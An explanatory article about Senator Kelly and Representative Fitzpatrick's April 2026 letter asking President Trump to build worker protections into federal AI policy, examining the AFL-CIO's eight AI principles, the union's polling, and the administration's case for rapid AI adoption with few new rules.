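# The Kelly–Fitzpatrick letter asking President Trump to center workers in AI policy

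## The letter, its authors and what it asked for

On April 6, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote to President Donald Trump about artificial intelligence (AI) in the workplace. They asked the administration to include worker protections in federal AI policy, agency guidance, and the terms on which the government buys AI systems. They cited as a model *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*, a paper that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, published in October 2025.

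The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO) has 65 member unions representing nearly 15 million workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. The member unions do most of the negotiating with employers. The federation lobbies, endorses candidates and works out common positions, such as its AI principles, which set out eight priorities ranging from stronger bargaining rights to better government purchasing practices.

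The letter puts collective bargaining near the center of AI policy. In collective bargaining, an employer and a union negotiate a contract that is enforceable against both. A nurses' union might use it to win sixty days' warning before a hospital brings in scheduling software, and could file a grievance if the hospital gave no warning. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-aligned think tank, gives the usual union rationale that workers need a counterweight to employers' power as employers deploy the technology.

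Federal procurement is the purchase of goods and services by US government agencies, under rules that can set conditions on sellers. For instance, an agency could decline to buy a hiring tool unless the vendor disclosed what data the tool draws on. Agency guidance consists of instructions and advice that the executive branch issues without a new law, such as the White House budget office's memoranda on how agencies must manage their software. A president can change both within the limits of existing statutes, without a vote in Congress. Kelly and Fitzpatrick relied on this power when they wrote that the administration could take "immediate steps" while Congress continued its work on legislation. The phrase appears in FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*, the most detailed press report on the letter.

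Senator Mark Kelly's press release, *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, links to the full text of the letter. This account is based on the release and on press reports, which quote the letter at length. Neither the release nor the reports name any signatory besides Kelly and Fitzpatrick. Others may have signed, since congressional offices often say that a member "leads" a letter when colleagues have added their names, and the release's title uses that word.

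### The requests

Kelly and Fitzpatrick presented worker protection as a source of national strength. This suited their reader, because the administration's AI initiatives, as Gila Herald's *Bipartisan lawmakers urge the Trump Administration to adopt AFL-CIO's worker-centered AI principles* noted, include efforts to keep American leadership amid competition with China. The two wrote that making AI benefit workers is a matter of fairness and also "essential to U.S. global competitiveness, economic leadership, and long-term security". They argued that AI can bring new industries and opportunities, but that how much it brings depends on the skill and judgment of the workers who use it, so fulfilling its promise depends on involving them. They also warned, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that without safeguards automated systems can "displace workers or concentrate decision-making power".

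Kelly and Fitzpatrick claimed in the letter that involving workers makes AI more productive and that doing so protects workers from harm. The second claim could be true even if the first were false. They cited no studies for either in the passages reported in the press.

Their broadest request was for "worker-centered guardrails" in federal AI policy, guidance and procurement. The phrase covers the letter's more specific demands on information, training, human judgment and recourse. Policy, meaning a president's orders and proposals to Congress, can in principle affect every employer, while guidance mostly binds the agencies that receive it and procurement conditions apply only to companies that sell to the government. Kelly and Fitzpatrick seem to have expected some effect beyond government, since they argued that it could "set the standard" by making sure that AI systems in public settings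 are transparent, accountable and responsibly designed. Such a standard would affect private employers that sell nothing to the government only indirectly, through the products that vendors chose to build.

Ripon Advance's *Fitzpatrick calls on Trump to make federal AI policy, guidance worker-centered* has the longest quotations on the request that workers be informed about AI. Workers should know how their employer uses AI, what data it collects and how decisions are made. A warehouse might use algorithmic management, which is the use of software to schedule, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. The company can easily tell its staff that software sets their pace and that hand-held scanners log every pause. Explaining why one worker received a warning and another did not is harder. The software vendor may treat its scoring method as a trade secret, or the statistical model may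 be hard to explain briefly. A rule that only required employers to disclose that they use the software would satisfy part of the request, but it would not tell disciplined workers what they most want to know, which is why they were disciplined.

The same passage asks for "meaningful opportunities for training, retraining, and input", both while employers and vendors are developing the tools and when they introduce them. Training presumably means learning to work with a new system, and retraining means preparing for different work once a system has taken over the old tasks. The letter also endorses "fair notice", one of the commitments Kelly and Fitzpatrick drew from the AFL-CIO paper. These measures would give workers warning and some preparation, but they wouldn't stop an employer from replacing people with software. In July 2025, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group,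 complained to FedScoop about the White House's AI Action Plan, saying "there's nothing that talks about preventing people from losing jobs". The complaint applies nearly as well to Kelly and Fitzpatrick's requests nine months later, although their letter named displacement as a danger.

Kelly and Fitzpatrick also wrote that human judgment "must remain central" and that workers should have recourse if software influences which tasks they get, how they are rated, or whether they are hired or kept on. These are separate protections, since a company could have a manager decide every dismissal but allow no appeal, or let software decide and allow one. They asked for both, but the published passages do not specify how much a human must do. A supervisor who approves forty automated recommendations in an hour barely exercises judgment, and the passages do not call for each decision to be examined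 by someone with the power to change it. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, was blunter in a speech that Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* reported the same month. One thing she wanted to forbid employers to do was "fire us by app just because a machine told you to".

The request on collective bargaining has the strongest wording. Kelly and Fitzpatrick wrote that bargaining "must be a central avenue" for workers to influence the design, implementation and governance of AI on the job. Union contracts commonly deal with implementation and governance, and can set when a tool is introduced and what managers may do with its output. Design is harder to bargain over because an outside vendor usually does it, and the contract binds the employer, not the vendor. A union can still influence design by getting the employer to refuse certain products. Workers without a union have no such contract,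 so they depend on the letter's other requests.

It was also the request the administration was least likely to welcome. FedScoop described the Trump administration as "especially hostile" toward collective bargaining rights for federal employees. Fitzpatrick had helped lead a House bill to restore those rights. Elsewhere in the letter, the two lawmakers used softer language, writing of "collaboration between labor and management" and asking that employers use AI to improve safety, job quality and productivity without undermining privacy or bypassing workers' organizations.

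Last, Kelly and Fitzpatrick asked the administration to include labor organizations, frontline workers and workforce experts in its continuing work on AI policy. FedScoop observed that the White House had compiled its AI Action Plan with "seemingly heavy input" from industry, so the request was clearly aimed at that influence. It is probably the easiest request in the letter to grant, since an official can invite a union to a meeting without changing any rule. The administration could also grant it in form only, by inviting comments on a finished draft instead of offering a seat on the body that writes it.

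### What the letter left out

Like any letter from members of Congress, the Kelly–Fitzpatrick letter has no legal force. It does not oblige the president to act or reply, and it gives workers no rights they could enforce in court. Its published passages also contain few specifics. They set no deadline beyond a call for "immediate steps", include no draft contract language, and name no agency action, such as revising a particular memorandum or issuing a new Labor Department rule. They also do not say who would pay for the retraining.

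The letter's vagueness would make it hard for an outsider to tell whether the administration had complied. If the Labor Department published a page of advice on telling employees about AI, the White House could call that a worker-centered guardrail, Kelly and Fitzpatrick could reply that they had meant something enforceable, and the letter's wording would be consistent with either reading. But members of opposing parties can sign a general statement more easily than a detailed one, and a page of contract clauses would have made it harder for Kelly and Fitzpatrick to insist that "this is not a partisan issue." They also directed the White House to the AFL-CIO paper, which is more detailed than the letter.

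### The addressees and the response

Besides Trump, the letter went to four officials, whom FedScoop listed with the posts they held in April 2026. Lori Chavez-DeRemer was secretary of labor, David Sacks advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, Michael Kratsios directed its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Marco Rubio was acting national security advisor. The choice of Rubio fits the letter's argument about competitiveness and security. More surprisingly, the list leaves out the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, which issues the government-wide instructions on how agencies use and buy AI. Because the letter was about guidance and procurement, the director was arguably the most relevant official after the president.

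Labor Secretary Chavez-DeRemer, the addressee with the most direct responsibility for workers, resigned amid misconduct allegations within two weeks of the letter. Keith Sonderling, whom the Senate had confirmed as deputy secretary in March 2025, became acting secretary on April 20, and Trump then nominated him for the post. States Newsroom's *US Senate panel advances Trump Labor Department nominee* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted 12 to 11 along party lines on July 30 to send the nomination to the full Senate.

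Shuler praised the letter in a statement in the release from Kelly's office, and spoke of working with "Republicans and Democrats alike". Coverage came mainly from outlets that follow government technology or the lawmakers' home states and parties. None reported a reply from the White House, and no later public reply is known.

There was little reason to expect a warm response. In March the White House had sent Congress its AI framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations that, Bloomberg Government noted, left out protections against workplace discrimination. By October, Shuler was calling AI the biggest threat to jobs in a very long time and Trump was disagreeing, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), published in the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden shortly before the midterm elections. Trump could in principle reject Shuler's view of the threat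 and still accept a rule on notice or appeals.

About three weeks after the letter, the federation's technology institute joined the Economic Policy Institute and others in making similar demands of Congress. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces that appeal, which 40 organizations backed at first and two more joined in May. Shuler also told Semafor that unions would try to make AI "a key driver" in coming elections.

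### Why these two lawmakers

The April letter was part of Senator Mark Kelly's longer effort on AI and work, which included a plan called "AI for America", published in September 2025. Kelly's announcement of the plan, *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap to Make AI Work* (2025), gives a figure of up to 12 million job transitions by 2030, as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. Job transitions are moves between kinds of work, a broader category than layoffs. Kelly's *Kelly, Warner, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Letter Pushing for Better Federal Data* describes another bipartisan letter, which pressed the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data on how AI is affecting the workforce. MeriTalk reported that in March 2026 Kelly spoke of wanting to avoid "a tremendous amount of regret" twenty years later.

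Kelly's later work shows that the letter asked for much less than he thought necessary. In September 2026 he introduced a bill, described in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), that would make the companies gaining most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers and communities. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes union leaders who support the bill, including Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters. A tax on technology companies needs a majority in Congress, whereas the letter's requests in April needed only a willing president and could attract a Republican co-author.

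Fitzpatrick came to the letter more through his ties to unions than through AI policy. He represented Pennsylvania's 1st District, which covers Bucks County and part of Montgomery County in the Philadelphia suburbs, and had courted organized labor from the start. Gene DiGirolamo, a local Republican long backed by unions, recalled in WHYY's *Labor support for Fitzpatrick gives Democrats tougher road* that Fitzpatrick came to him during the first campaign and said, "I want to meet all the labor people." The AFL-CIO scores members of Congress on how often they vote its way. After about four years in the House, Fitzpatrick had a lifetime score of 56%, high for a Republican, and a score of 86% for 2019 alone.

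Labor groups endorsed Fitzpatrick in the months after the letter. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest union of federal workers, backed him on May 19, along with Rob Bresnahan, another Pennsylvania Republican (AFGE, 2026). On July 22 the Pennsylvania AFL-CIO endorsed Fitzpatrick, the only Republican congressional candidate on its list, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He told the paper that the unions were "like family". The Brian Fitzpatrick campaign's *AFL-CIO MAKES BRIAN FITZPATRICK ITS ONLY REPUBLICAN FEDERAL ENDORSEMENT IN AMERICA* announced the national federation's endorsement and said more than 40 unions backed him.

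The April letter can hardly have decided the AFL-CIO's support, even though the timing fits and a Republican in a swing district had good reason to want the federation's name on campaign literature. Voting scores from years earlier show that the relationship was already old, and the letter required little of Kelly and Fitzpatrick. The AFL-CIO more clearly benefited, because it got a Republican's signature under its own AI program while Republicans held the White House.

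On September 24, as Trump met President Xi Jinping of China, Fitzpatrick and the Democrat Tom Suozzi, co-chairs of a bipartisan House group, sent Trump a second letter about AI with the group's AI members. According to the summary in Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), they wanted international standards for advanced AI, cooperation with China on testing and incident reporting, and consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The summary doesn't mention the workplace.

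Fitzpatrick lost his seat on November 3, 2026, despite union backing. The Democrat Bob Harvie, a Bucks County commissioner, beat him by more than 5 percentage points in a district that Fitzpatrick had carried by more than 13 two years before. WHYY's *Blue wave in Bucks* (2026) attributed the upset to the cost of living, a backlash against Trump and an unusually contentious campaign. Harvie had attacked Fitzpatrick for holding no public town halls and for not standing up to the president, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Bob Harvie wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Neither explanation includes AI. When Fitzpatrick's term ends in January 2027, the letter's requests will lose their Republican sponsor in Congress.

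## The AFL-CIO's eight AI principles and the case for them

Kelly and Fitzpatrick left the details of worker protection to the union paper they recommended, the AFL-CIO's four-page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of its demands are specific, such as a worker's right to appeal a software-generated schedule. But the federation repeatedly writes that something "must" happen, usually without saying whether Congress, a state legislature, a regulator or a union contract should bring it about.

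### What the federation demands, and of whom

The first principle is collective bargaining. The federation wants employers to negotiate with workers over the adoption of a technology, not just its consequences after management has bought it. If AI eliminates jobs, the federation wants workers to get "proper advanced notice of a reduction in jobs or job functions", along with income support, help finding new work, and training. It doesn't say whether employers or taxpayers would pay for the support.

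The federal WARN Act of 1988 already requires larger employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Congress wrote it with factory closures in mind, as Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) noted, and it is poorly suited to remote workers, contractors and gradual layoffs. A company that dismissed a dozen people would normally not have to warn them. The federation's wording would require notice in that case, and the phrase "job functions" would extend the rule to people who keep their jobs. If an insurer's software took over half of its claims adjusters' work, the adjusters would have a right to advance notice even if none of them were laid off. A union contract can guarantee such notice to the workers it covers, but other workers would need a new law.

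The federation also wants the government to stop employers from using AI against unions, for instance with systems that alert managers when someone says the word "union". This would need little new law, because spying on workers for supporting a union is already illegal, as the Economic Policy Institute pointed out in public comments. Yet employers face charges of threats, surveillance or harassment in nearly a third of union election campaigns. In effect, the federation is asking for more enforcement by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices union rights in most of the private sector.

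The second and sixth principles both concern software that manages people, and they overlap a good deal. Workers would have a right to know what data an employer collects about them and how it uses the data, "with clear consent and opt-in requirements". Opt-in means the employer may collect nothing until the worker agrees. By contrast, the ACLU's *Letter to Chair Burrows re EEOC priorities on automated systems* (2024) said that the law did not explicitly require employers even to disclose that they used such tools. The federation also wants employers to test AI systems before and during use, and wants legal protection for employees who report harm.

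A human would have to "meaningfully" review decisions made by software, though the federation doesn't define that word. Workers could appeal decisions on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, and employers would have to explain those decisions in terms they could understand. Including hiring would protect job applicants, whom union contracts seldom cover. Workers could also use their professional judgment to override AI without retaliation, especially where safety is at stake. For example, a nurse could treat a patient whom a triage program had ranked as low priority, when an appeal would come too late to help.

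The federation wants to back these rights with liability, including "significant financial penalties" to deter harmful systems and compensate the people they hurt. It writes that AI "systems" must be held liable, but the preceding sentence makes it clear enough that this means AI companies and employers. It is unclear how the two would share the blame. A software vendor could say that the employer misused the product, and the employer could say that it trusted the vendor. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that a union member in one of the federation's focus groups feared a third excuse, that companies would say "nobody made that decision. It was the AI".

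Two other principles concern public spending. When the government funds AI research, the federation wants worker and union participation to be "a requirement", presumably as a condition of the grant. This would not cover research that companies fund themselves, which includes most work on the leading AI models. Under the procurement principle, federal, state and local agencies should not buy systems that are unsafe, harm public employees or worsen services. They also should not introduce any AI tool that affects work or services without first negotiating with the workforce and its unions "in early stages of development". The federation asks for negotiation and collaboration, but not a veto. Since agencies often buy finished software, "early" would usually have to mean early in the agency's planning.

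The federation objects to "low-quality band-aid" training programs and wants governments and employers to use joint labor-management partnerships and registered apprenticeships, which combine a paid job with instruction under government-approved standards. It has an institutional interest in this approach because unions run many of these programs. The federation describes union training centers as the country's largest training institution after the Defense Department. The paper gives no enrollment or job-placement figures to support the preference.

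The copyright principle is aimed more at AI developers than at employers. Under it, developers should not train models on creative works without "explicit consent and compensation", and performers and athletes should keep control of their voices and likenesses. The unions and the administration are fairly close on likenesses. The White House's March framework also called for protecting them, which could help unions in contract talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

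The last principle would bar algorithms that exclude people because of race, gender, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Civil rights law already forbids much of this, and the federation's main complaint is that AI makes discrimination hard to detect and challenge. Under the same principle, the federation also asks for "serious consequences" outside the workplace for those who use AI to undermine democracy, with election deepfakes as an example. It doesn't specify an offense, penalty or enforcing agency.

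The bills the federation supports give a better idea of the laws it wants. Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board who now leads the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, told Axios that the institute backs several, including the AI Civil Rights Act, on discrimination; the No Fakes Act, on digital likenesses; the Stop Spying Bosses Act, on surveillance; and the No Robot Bosses Act, on automated management. None of these four is mainly about collective bargaining, the federation's first priority.

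### A warehouse buys management software

A privately owned warehouse with 300 employees might buy a program that reads workers' hand-held scanners, sets each person an hourly quota and sends the manager a weekly list of people to dismiss. Real warehouses may be close to this. According to People's World, Amazon workers' badges record when they leave their stations, even for the restroom, and an algorithm can generate a dismissal for too much "time off task."

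If the workers have a union, the bargaining principle would apply before the purchase. The union might ask for a ceiling on the quota, or for a clause against dismissing anyone on scanner data alone. If the company agreed to such a clause and later broke it, the union could file a grievance, and an arbitrator could order the company to reinstate the dismissed worker. Most warehouses, like most American workplaces, have no union. Unions represented 11.2% of US workers in 2025, according to an Economic Policy Institute analysis that Axios cited.

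When the program starts, the company would have to explain what the scanners record and ask each worker to agree to it. The federation promises protection from retaliation to workers who appeal a decision or override a machine, but it doesn't mention those who refuse consent. Most people who need the job will sign the form, so opt-in consent would protect them only if a law or contract also said that they could not lose shifts or pay for refusing.

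When the federation launched the principles, one of its state leaders warned of "brutal production quotas set by algorithms", but the paper's list of decisions that workers could appeal leaves out quotas and the pace of work. A picker (a worker who collects items for orders) could appeal a warning for missing a quota, but perhaps not the quota itself. The required testing for danger might show that a pace injures people, and the right to override AI might let the picker slow down when a stack of boxes looked unstable.

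Suppose a picker with a bad knee falls behind and appears on the dismissal list. The principles would require the manager to review the case properly, give a reason the picker can understand and allow an appeal. If the program had in effect penalized a disability, the picker could already complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, and then sue, but would first have to find out that the program was behind the dismissal. No general federal law gives workers a right to the review, the explanation or the appeal. Without a union contract, a worker would have to rely on state law, and only some states have begun to regulate AI at work.

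The No Robot Bosses Act would fill part of this gap. According to Robotics and Automation News' *US Congress debates 'no robot bosses' legislation*, the bill would stop employers from relying primarily or exclusively on automated systems to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss people, and require human oversight, disclosure to workers and training for those who use the systems. The July 2023 Senate version stalled in committee, but a bipartisan group has since reintroduced the bill.

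If the picker were injured because of the quota, the liability principle would apply. An injured American worker normally receives workers' compensation and in exchange cannot sue the employer for negligence. Making the software vendor pay as well would probably have more effect than allowing another claim against the warehouse.

Finally, suppose the program works so well that the company dismisses 40 pickers. The WARn Act usually applies only when at least 50 people lose their jobs, so under federal law the company could dismiss them without notice. The federation wants workers like these to get notice, income support and retraining. It opposes using AI to "jettison millions of workers", but nothing in the paper would clearly forbid these dismissals.

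In a speech on April 28, 2026, Liz Shuler told a story about a real worker, but two reports describe the software's role in it differently. In the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, the person worked for Amazon, had back pain, was refused a transfer because of an algorithm, and died on the job. In Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), the worker reported feeling ill, and an AI system told them to keep working or risk being fired. Neither report adds evidence beyond Shuler's word. The story shows what the federation fears, but it is weak evidence that an algorithm caused a death.

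### What Kelly and Fitzpatrick kept and what they dropped

Compared with the paper, the letter covers bargaining and information well, but it has little detail on almost every measure that would cost a company money. The table is based on the passages of the letter that Kelly's office and the press published.

| The federation's demand | What Kelly and Fitzpatrick wrote |
|---|---|
| Bargaining over new technology | The same, in strong terms |
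| Knowledge of what data employers collect | The same |
| Advance notice of lost jobs or job functions | Weaker: "fair notice" |
| Income support and retraining | Retraining only |
| Human review and a right of appeal | Weaker: human judgment "must remain central", and workers should have "recourse" |
| A right to override AI | Nothing |
| Opt-in consent to data collection | Nothing beyond a general mention of privacy |
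| Liability and financial penalties | Nothing beyond the word "accountability" |
| Consent and pay for training on creative work | Nothing |
| Union roles in publicly funded research | Weaker: worker input as companies develop tools |
| No agency adoption without early negotiation | Weaker: transparent, accountable systems in public settings |
| A bar on discriminatory algorithms | Nothing |

The omission of liability matters most, because the federation relies on penalties to make employers without unions take the other rules seriously. Kelly and Fitzpatrick did list accountability among the things the principles call for, but an agency could claim to meet that standard by naming an official to answer questions. Omitting opt-in consent matters less than it appears to, since consent may do little to protect someone who needs the wages. The closest they came to addressing copyright was a line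 in MeriTalk about respect for people whose "skill and creativity make innovation possible", which imposes no obligation on AI developers.

The need for a Republican signature seems to explain only some of these gaps. A letter from Democrats alone a month earlier allows a rough check. On March 5 the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), Debbie Dingell, Steven Horsford, Donald Norcross and Mark Pocan, wrote to a House Democratic commission that was preparing its own AI policy. Their letter followed the federation's list almost item by item and included copyright, civil rights and the integrity of democracy, so bipartisanship may well explain why the April letter omits those subjects. But like the April letter, it didn't mention liability, penalties or opt-in consent, and referred only to "accountability".

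The federation has also shortened its own list when writing to politicians. In a November 2025 letter to Congress, Shuler (2025) wrote that the principles include privacy, transparency, safety, accountability, training, and workers' and civil rights. She did not name bargaining or copyright in that list. Summaries tend to omit the demands that are hardest to meet, whoever writes them, and this probably explains some of the vagueness in the Kelly–Fitzpatrick letter.

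Kelly and Fitzpatrick added a request that labor representatives help make federal AI policy. In its paper, the AFL-CIO proposes a role for unions in research projects, workplaces and agency purchasing, but does not explicitly request one in White House policymaking.

### The unions' argument

The federation first argues that working people know what a job needs from day to day "better than a distant engineer, software developer or senior executive", and that new technology usually fails because the people installing it ignored workers. Shuler's examples in the April 28 speech, as the National Press Club reported, included AI systems that replaced bartenders in Las Vegas but could not tell when a guest had drunk too much. A bartender could have pointed out this problem before the bar bought the system.

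By itself, this is only a reason for employers to consult their staff, which a sensible employer would do without any rule because botched software costs money. The unions answer that employers don't bear all of the damage. When a quota is too fast, the warehouse ships more parcels while pickers injure their backs. When a program takes over the skilled part of a job, the company saves on wages and the worker's skill loses its value. The federation says companies took the gains from earlier rounds of globalization and automation, including the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), while working families bore the losses. Such an employer may listen carefully to workers about how to make the software run but hardly at all about whether the pace is safe.

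One picker who refuses such terms or asks for higher pay is easy to replace and often doesn't know what the scanner records. The ACLU called this a "severe information disadvantage", and the organizations that wrote to Congress in April described "persistent power imbalances" in favor of employers. The federation puts bargaining first because three hundred pickers who object together are much harder to replace. It treats disclosure as both a right in itself and a condition for bargaining, since a union cannot negotiate over a system it doesn't know about.

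The argument is strongest when it rests on the risks workers face. People who may be injured or dismissed because of a decision have a fair claim to notice, a reason and an appeal, even if they know nothing about software. The claim that workers' knowledge leads to better technology is weaker. Warehouse pickers know their present job, but that doesn't make them good judges of a warehouse laid out for robots, and they have a stake in the outcome. The federation cites no studies in the paper to show that worker involvement produces better technology, though researchers could test this. Bargaining also mainly serves people who already have a job and a union. Applicants, contractors and customers take no part in those negotiations, so the federation's proposals on appeals, civil rights and liability would matter more to them.

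### Whether the principles are nonpartisan

Kelly and Fitzpatrick described the principles to Trump as "nonpartisan", which is accurate as to the paper's wording. The federation names no party or politician in it and blames "elected officials" in general for trusting technology companies. Its chief example of a past mistake is NAFTA, which Trump has attacked for years.

The federation launched the paper in a different tone. In the AFL-CIO press release, Chrissy Lynch, president of its Massachusetts branch and co-chair of its state task force on AI, said that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had let billionaire executives "bulldoze the rights and jobs of working-class families". In the same release, the federation accused the White House and some members of Congress of trying to shield the AI industry from liability. A request for liability in the April letter would have gone to the people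 the federation had accused of blocking it. That may be another reason the letter didn't include one, along with the general habit of leaving liability out.

Union leaders have criticized Democrats too. Shuler said in April, "We don't care if you're Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump", and promised to hold both accountable. At the federation's convention in June, Lynch called an AI executive order by Newsom, California's Democratic governor, "not helpful" because it offered more research and no action, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). That criticism is still milder than accusing a president of bulldozing people's rights.

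Some of the principles are more partisan than others. The No Robot Bosses Act has sponsors from both parties, and the administration wants protection for digital likenesses. The parties in Congress have long disagreed over stronger bargaining rights, although Fitzpatrick supports them for federal workers. The Labor Caucus leaders described labor rights and AI rules as a program that "Democrats must" lead. A White House official could reasonably have judged that the paper was open to both parties but that the campaign behind it was hostile to the president.

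### The campaign around the letter

Kelly and Fitzpatrick sent Trump their April letter in the middle of that campaign, eleven days after the federation's March 26 Workers First AI Summit in Washington. *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (National AFL-CIO News, 2026) listed lawmakers, academics and corporate representatives among the summit's participants, and quoted Shuler on the need for "unconventional partnerships". Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reported that two days before the summit, technology executives, administration officials and members of Congress had met elsewhere in the city for an event that OpenAI, Google and other companies funded.

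Kelly and Fitzpatrick had presented worker protection as a way to win a technological competition. Shuler soon attacked the competition itself. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that at an April 16 press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders, she called the race to advance AI "at all costs", without protections for people, "reckless and dangerous". The two positions are compatible, since one can want to win a race and also want rules for it, but the federation was clearly not going to limit itself to the language its congressional allies had chosen for the White House.

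On April 28 Shuler told the National Press Club that unregulated AI was "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She said unions were "anti-greed", not against technology, and would use bargaining and strikes to win protections where they could until lawmakers acted. The coalition letter to Congress is dated the same day (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Its signers included unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates. The Future of Life Institute, better known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, joined in May.

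The coalition wanted federal law to set "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stronger rules. In the version the Economic Policy Institute published, the coalition praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data without naming any. It also accused the administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs", language that Kelly and Fitzpatrick had avoided in their letter three weeks earlier.

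By June, the federation's member unions had met in Minneapolis for their convention and easily passed a resolution that politicians could stand with "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits" or with working people, but not with both, according to Axios. Leaders at the convention also differed from Sanders by rejecting a moratorium on new data centers, which building trades unions expect to provide well-paid work.

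### What the federation's survey found

Shuler has supported the principles with polling, mainly a 2026 survey the federation conducted with the firm David Binder Research. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reported that more than 90% of "working people" favored job and privacy protections from AI. According to People's World, the pollsters surveyed 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an oversample of 364 union members. In an oversample, pollsters interview extra people from a group so that they can analyze it separately, then reduce the group's weight in the total.

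The respondents were voters, and some had no job, since the federation reports one result only for "those currently working". In her April 28 speech, Shuler described a four-month survey of more than 1,200 workers. Those figures don't match the poll's, perhaps because she was including other parts of the research, which also involved focus groups. The published margin of error, 2.9 percentage points, is what a simple random sample of 1,164 would give. Weighting normally makes the true margin somewhat larger, but not by enough to cast doubt on majorities of 90%.

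The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The most popular item, with 95% support, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on matters affecting individual workers' employment. That is a specific rule, so the support for it is informative. Another 92% supported "guardrails against misuse of AI in the workplace", but few people favor misuse, so this result shows little about which uses they would restrict. None of the published items mentions a drawback, such as slower hiring or higher prices, and support for most rules drops when pollsters name one.

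The survey also found that 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI monitors them. Only 7% of those with jobs said their employer had told them how or when it does, and 70% said it had not. Shuler calls this a "10-to-1 gap", which matches the 70% and the 7%. But the federation presents it as the gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them, which would be 94 to 7, or about 13 to 1. Only about half of the respondents said their employers used AI at all, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the 70% must include many workers whose employers have no AI monitoring to disclose. The survey therefore shows that disclosure is rare, but not how much secret monitoring there is.

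The federation also says that working people "overwhelmingly" trust unions on AI. In the survey, 38% rated unions positively and 12% negatively, which gives the net score of +26 in the federation's press release. Positive ratings were much lower for Democrats (17%), Republicans (10%) and employers (6%), but most respondents did not rate unions positively either.

For its claim of broad agreement, the federation drew on separate polling that produced lower numbers. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 85% of voters agreed that workers must know if AI monitors them, 79% wanted meaningful human oversight, and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce AI. According to the federation, Democrats and Republicans differed by only 3 to 6 points on such questions. This is the best evidence that this part of its program is nonpartisan,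 at least among voters.

Bargaining, for which Kelly and Fitzpatrick used their firmest language, was the least popular protection in the Binder survey. People's World reports that 75% of voters supported strengthening union contracts, which is still a large majority but 20 points below support for a human decision-maker.

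## The administration's and employers' case for rapid adoption with few new rules

Large majorities in the federation's polls wanted rules on AI at work, but the Trump administration would rather rely on growth and training. Its officials expect faster AI adoption to create jobs, public programs to prepare people for them, and existing law to deal with employers who misuse the technology. Employers' organizations mostly support this approach, though more for reasons of cost and flexibility than of national power.

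### Growth, China and jobs

The White House published the administration's fullest case in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, and Kelly and Fitzpatrick later addressed their letter to all three. The plan describes a race in which the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. According to the plan, winning requires American companies to build the best AI and American businesses, hospitals and government offices to use it.

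The need for wide use probably explains much of the administration's dislike of new workplace rules. According to the plan, large organizations adopt AI too slowly because of complex regulation, but also because people distrust the technology and lack clear standards for managing its risks. The plan's remedy is a "try-first" culture, with test sites where companies can experiment and national standards for particular industries. A union could use the same diagnosis to argue for new rules, since nurses might well distrust a triage program less if they knew how it ranks patients and were allowed to overrule it.

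The plan gives several reasons to expect more jobs: building data centers, chip factories and power plants employs people directly, new industries will hire, and higher productivity should raise living standards. It says AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Yet a few pages later it directs money to people affected by "AI-related job displacement". The administration evidently expects some replacement, so the earlier sentence is better read as a hope than as a forecast.

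Trump has been more confident. In an interview, the British channel GB News asked him whether the government was doing enough to protect workers from AI. He answered that AI would "create millions of jobs because it's going to create business", according to Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026). He said the jobs it had created so far were construction jobs. He also conceded "some negatives" but expected them to be sorted out.

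Construction is evidence of hiring, but most of that work ends when the building opens, and an insurance adjuster who loses their job would need years of training to become an electrician. The public is also unconvinced. In a Pew Research Center survey that Tech Times UK cites, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, as did 39% of AI experts, who were far more optimistic about the technology in general.

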